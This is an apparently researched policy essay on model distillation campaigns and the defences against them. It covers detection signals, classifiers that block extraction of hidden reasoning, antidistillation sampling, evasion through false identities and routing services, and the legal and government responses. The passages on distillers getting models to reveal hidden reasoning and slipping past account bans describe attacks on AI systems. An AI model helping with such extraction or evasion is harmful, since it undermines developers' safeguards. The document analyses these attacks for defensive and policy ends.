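CNAS sorts the signs of distillation into four groups: what the requests ask for, who sends them, where on the internet they come from, and how the sender behaves over time. Anthropic used request metadata and traces of the infrastructure behind one campaign to attribute it to MiniMax. In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI also tell developers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for traffic on the scale of a large business.

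One request rarely gives a distiller away, but many related ones can. Suppose a certain kind of request is $r$ times as likely to come from a distiller as from an ordinary customer. If each request counts as independent evidence, then after $n$ of them

$$\text{odds of distillation} = \text{initial odds} \times r^n$$

If one customer in 1,000 is a distiller, and a distiller is $r = 1.1$ times as likely as an ordinary customer to send each request, a single request barely changes the odds that a customer is a distiller. A hundred independent requests raise those odds to about 14 to 1. Real requests from one customer resemble each other, so the evidence builds up more slowly, and the developer has to know which requests came from the same customer.

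Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, consider this kind of detection a very important research direction. They judged from public reports that developers were mostly recognising campaigns in hindsight. Anthropic has since become faster. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began.

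Identity checks work before an account has sent anything. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access in China, and it can enforce that rule only if it knows who its customers are. No developer has published a figure for how much distillation such checks prevent. The checks take honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and some small customers can't produce the right documents. A developer could limit the burden by checking only accounts that want to send a lot of traffic. CNAS wants CAISI to help write guidance on verifying business customers, because smaller developers have less experience spotting distillers.

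### Hiding the reasoning

Anthropic found that a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while a student trained on summaries of the traces scored 71.8%. Hiding the full traces therefore made the student worse, but a model that scores 71.8% is still a capable programmer. How much the summaries contributed to that score depends on how well the student did before the training.

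OpenAI found a gap in the same direction on programming and defensive security work. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI's student models had also gone through a light round of reinforcement learning, which makes the comparison more realistic.

Both companies already hid full traces and have now made them harder to extract. Anthropic did this in three ways:

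- New customers who connect their software to its latest models can't edit the earlier part of a conversation, and older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
- A two-stage classifier blocks attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning. It wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of honest requests.
- Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since 24 September they pay for the blocked requests too.

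OpenAI's system discards hidden reasoning when someone edits an earlier message. It also checks for leaked reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools. In the company's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

These are large improvements, but each company judged its own defences. OpenAI tested the methods its own staff had thought of, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's figure refers to reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be collecting many ordinary answers.

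A 99% cut leaves a tenth as much text as a 90% cut. The table applies both cuts to two of the summer's campaigns, using Lambert's estimate of tokens per exchange and assuming that all text fell by the same share. For comparison, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 6.4 billion tokens.

| Campaign | Tokens collected | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, May to July | 1.4–3.8 trillion | 140–380 billion | 14–38 billion |
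| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 113–303 billion | 11–30 billion | 1.1–3.0 billion |

If defences cut the text collected by 99%, Alibaba would still have more than twice as much as DeepSeek used for R1. After the same cut, DeepSeek's two weeks of collecting would yield less than half of what it used for R1, so it would need at least a month to collect that much. The defences may therefore hamper a short campaign badly but a long one much less.

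Some of this protection burdens honest users. Some developers have to rewrite software that relied on editing conversations. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can also block many honest requests. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches 90% of those. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 extraction attempts and up to 999 honest requests. About half of the blocked requests could therefore be honest, and the customers who sent them might still be charged for them.

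O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning. Users pay for the reasoning tokens, which often contain the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. If users can't read them, a faulty process may run for longer before anyone stops it. A summary preserves some of the warning but may leave out the detail that would have alerted an expert.

Blocking distillers also costs the developer revenue, because they are paying customers. Anthropic said publicly that it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of their traffic. A company with weaker finances, or one that cares less about copying, has a reason to keep serving them.

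### Giving distillers a weaker teacher

A developer can have a weaker model answer suspicious requests, so that a distiller trains on worse answers. In its launch text for Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic promised that users would be able to see when it intervened against distillation. A user whom the company wrongly suspected would then at least know why the answer was worse.

No developer has published a measurement of how much this weakens a student model. Javaheri and colleagues do think it sensible to restrict answers in a single dangerous field, and they mention a report that Fable 5's cyber safeguards stopped a rival from using the model to improve its own hacking ability. Blocking exploits affects few customers because few need them, but most would not accept a model that was weaker at all programming.

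Anthropic announced that it would make Fable 5 less effective at helping users build rival frontier models, without telling those users. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The three US agencies recommend a similar measure, which is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the copying is less useful.

### Answers that teach less

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known method for altering answers. A language model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence. The method makes the teacher more likely to produce the continuations that would most harm a student's training, as long as the teacher already gives them a high enough probability.

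The developer doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta_P)$ its loss on some task, such as mathematics, where a higher loss means worse performance. For each token $v$ that the teacher might write next, the developer would like to know how much one step of training on $v$ would raise the proxy's loss:

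$$\Delta(v) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_P} \log p(v \mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far and $\eta$ is the size of the training step. Computing this directly would mean a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word. Savani and colleagues avoid that with a little calculus. For small steps, $\Delta(v)/\eta$ approaches the inner product of two gradients, that of the loss and that of $\log p(v)$. An inner product is the same in either order, so the developer can shift the proxy once in the direction that makes it worse, and then see which tokens the worse version favours:

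$$\hat{\Delta}(v) = \frac{\log p(v \mid x_{1:t};\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(v \mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)}{\epsilon}, \qquad g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$$

The developer computes $g$ in advance and stores both versions of the proxy. Each new token then requires only one run of each version. The teacher, with weights $\theta_T$, draws its next token with probability

$$\frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log p(v \mid x_{1:t};\theta_T) + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(v)\right)$$

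$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method changes the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, and that $\hat{\Delta}$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the probabilities become about 48% and 52%, so the teacher is now slightly more likely to produce the token that is worse for training a student.

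Savani and colleagues tried this with a teacher of 7 billion parameters and a student from a different model family than the proxy. The teacher could keep 70% accuracy while its traces left the student performing worse than if it had never trained on them. When they instead made the teacher's output more random by raising the temperature, its accuracy had to fall to 20% before the student performed as badly. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* reports the trade-off on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a loss of about 40% in the student's accuracy for a 20% drop in the teacher's.

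Altering a model's answers to hinder distillation makes the model worse for every customer, and work from 2026 suggests that it gives little protection. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* found that small, realistic changes in the assumptions about the distiller could reverse the conclusion about whether the method works. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether the damage to the copy lasts. They trained small student models on answers altered at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%, and then gave the students reinforcement learning, as any serious developer would. Students trained at the two milder settings almost caught up with a student of the unaltered teacher, and did better than a model trained without a teacher. The strongest setting did lasting harm, but mainly because the teacher had become so bad.

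The student models in that test had half a billion parameters and were trained only on mathematics, so the result might not hold for a frontier model that learns to program. The result is still plausible. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation mainly widens the range of problems a model can solve at least occasionally. Reinforcement learning then rewards the right solutions and weeds out the wrong ones, along with bad habits copied from the teacher.

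Unlike the published method, the agencies' advice is to alter answers only for suspected distillers. Ordinary customers would then keep the full model, and the developer could alter the suspects' answers much more heavily. But a customer whom the developer suspected by mistake would get subtly damaged work without warning. This could do more harm than a refusal, which only wastes time, because the customer may put a program with a hidden fault into use.

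### Limits that better defences don't remove

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that defences which treat each answer separately can prevent distillation, because what makes an answer useful to a customer also makes it useful for training a copy. If a mathematician asks for the steps of a proof, for example, the same steps could train a rival's model to prove theorems. Leaving some steps out makes the answer less useful to both, and the mathematician can switch to a competitor with a more helpful model.

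No company sees all of the traffic either. A developer may see little of the requests that reach its model through a cloud provider. Amazon, for example, promises its cloud customers that it won't share their inputs or the model's answers with the developer. This protects customers such as hospitals and law firms, but it also keeps a developer such as Anthropic from noticing a pattern in the requests. According to CNAS, routing services, which pass customers' requests to whichever model suits them, scatter a campaign's requests further. Distillers can also buy other people's past conversations with a model from data vendors, so some training data never passes through their own accounts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this trade harder to stop than direct collection.

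Once a developer publishes a distilled copy, other developers can train their own models on its outputs. Blocking five of six companies from distilling a model may therefore delay them only until the sixth publishes its copy. Anthropic has urged other developers and hosting companies to build defences like its own, because distillers can otherwise switch to a less protected model. But distilling that model may produce a weaker copy, so one company's defences still have some effect if its model is clearly ahead.

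### The government's response

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. It described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China. The memorandum committed the government to sharing information with US companies and looking for ways to hold the distillers accountable, but it created no new penalties.

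The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would require the State Department to regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. Officials would have to decide whether each belongs on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods. The government could also freeze the assets of listed companies.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, but it had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. The government had not used its existing powers either. In October, Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

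A US developer might lawfully keep serving a listed company because, as CNAS explains, the Commerce Department doesn't treat access to a model over the internet as a controlled good. CNAS wants Congress to close this gap with a second bill, the Remote Access Security Act. In the meantime, it proposes that the president declare an emergency and forbid US companies from serving named distillers. The government would first freeze the assets of resellers who give Chinese companies access to US models, and would freeze the Chinese developers' assets only if they kept distilling.

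US developers already refuse to serve these companies, so the campaigns used false identities. A legal ban could deter a company that needs foreign banks, investors or customers, but it would not make false identities easier to recognise.

Sharing information looks more useful, because each company sees only part of a campaign. CNAS and the three agencies recommend it. Lawyers at US companies worry that exchanging data with competitors might violate antitrust law or the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about customers. CNAS asks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that companies may share signals that don't reveal the content of conversations.

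CNAS suggests that AI companies share signs of copying through a system like the one technology companies use against terrorist material. Each company would turn suspicious prompts into hashes, short strings of characters that identify the text, and put them in a shared database. If the same hash turned up at OpenAI and at Amazon, both would know that they were probably looking at one campaign, without showing each other a customer's text. The Frontier Model Forum could run this exchange, although xAI, which makes Grok, was not a member in June. CNAS also suggests that the NSA tell companies who is behind disguised accounts.

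China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies. US companies could therefore lose business in China because of sanctions, but better detection at home carries little of that risk.

### Why intellectual property law fits poorly

Hansen's preferred bill has "theft" in its title, but distillation may not be theft under US law. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a commentary published by the legal research institute LawAI, examines the legal possibilities.

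Copyright protects a model's source code, which a distiller never sees, but not the model's answers, because US law requires a human author. Patents don't help much, since training on answers doesn't by itself copy a patented method, and the leading developers haven't claimed that it does. Trade secret law covers only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which an appeals court allowed a claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes from a public website. But that case involved a private database and allegedly copied code.

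Sokhansanj acknowledged in July that things would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but saw no evidence that they did. Two months later, Anthropic described a laboratory that had found ways to make Claude reveal its reasoning and had used them in a campaign. A trade secret claim over hidden reasoning now looks stronger, and the new defences would help show that the owner had tried to keep the reasoning secret.

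The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, could also be used against copying. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren*, breaking a website's terms of use has generally not been enough to violate the act, but getting back in under a false identity after a ban may violate it. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to extract protected records.

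The law is easier to use against the fraud that accompanies distillation than against distillation itself. This limit suits Sokhansanj, who fears that new property rights in a model's answers would protect the leading developers from competition more than they would protect the public. But it also makes guardrails harder to defend. A company that bought Claude's answers honestly and broke only the terms of use would probably escape the hacking law, and its copy could be just as dangerous as one made through fraud.

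He also wants CAISI to find out how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities before the government takes stronger measures. One reason for his doubt was that DeepSeek had become one of China's best developers with only 150,000 known exchanges with Claude. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic has counted over 12 million in two weeks. The study he proposes would still be useful, because a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a student model gained from them.

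### Objections from people who distil legitimately

Much of the AI industry distils. Elon Musk testified in court that AI companies generally distil one another's models and that xAI had done so, at least to some extent, with OpenAI's. OpenAI offers customers tools for training their own models on its answers, and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI used distillation to make its open-weight Olmo 3. Lambert recalls in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that some prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini. The White House's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models.

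Critics of H.R. 8283 worry that it would catch such people. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports their complaint that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of use, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. They would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with the systematic extraction of a model's abilities. They also want explicit protection for open-source work and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against each company on the State Department's list, since the government might otherwise depend on accusations from that company's competitors.

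These changes would have few drawbacks. The narrower definition would still cover the largest campaigns that Anthropic has documented, because they involved fake accounts and systematic collection. Safety research needs the protection. For example, Kaunismaa and colleagues had to train an open-weight model on a stronger model's answers to measure how much dangerous chemistry passes through permitted answers.

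Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects more broadly that the US government calls it fair use when US companies train on the world's writing, but a malicious attack when Chinese companies train on the output of US models. This is a good argument against treating model outputs as property. It is weaker against a policy based on safety, because a novelist whose book ends up in a training set loses income, while a copied model without guardrails can endanger people who have no stake in either company.

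### Restricting the copies themselves

Some proposals deal with copies that already exist. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the spread of Chinese open-weight models among US companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they called the trend a security risk that would take years to undo. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. A month earlier, Zhou had observed Washington taking the same approach, relying on procurement bans and domestic competition instead of a general ban.

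A procurement ban may reduce the government's dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it does almost nothing about misuse, because criminals wouldn't be bound by it and can download the weights from anywhere in the world. The ban would mainly affect law-abiding users. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own servers to analyse an attack, and a power company that wanted to do the same might not be allowed to.

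American open models could fill that gap for defenders, but anyone can strip the guardrails from those models too. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, still trails the best Chinese models. If American open models overtook the Chinese ones, guardrails would protect the public for less time, unless developers kept the most dangerous abilities out of the open models.

Measures by the copies' own developers address the problem more directly, because they can take effect before the weights are published. US sanctions would reach the developers only afterward. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test its safeguards, and Moonshot tried, with limited success, to remove hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. Neither company needed a US law to do so. An agreement that US and Chinese developers test their models for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights would cover every open-weight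 model they release, whether or not it was a copy. But it would require Chinese companies and officials to cooperate with the US government while it is threatening to sanction them.
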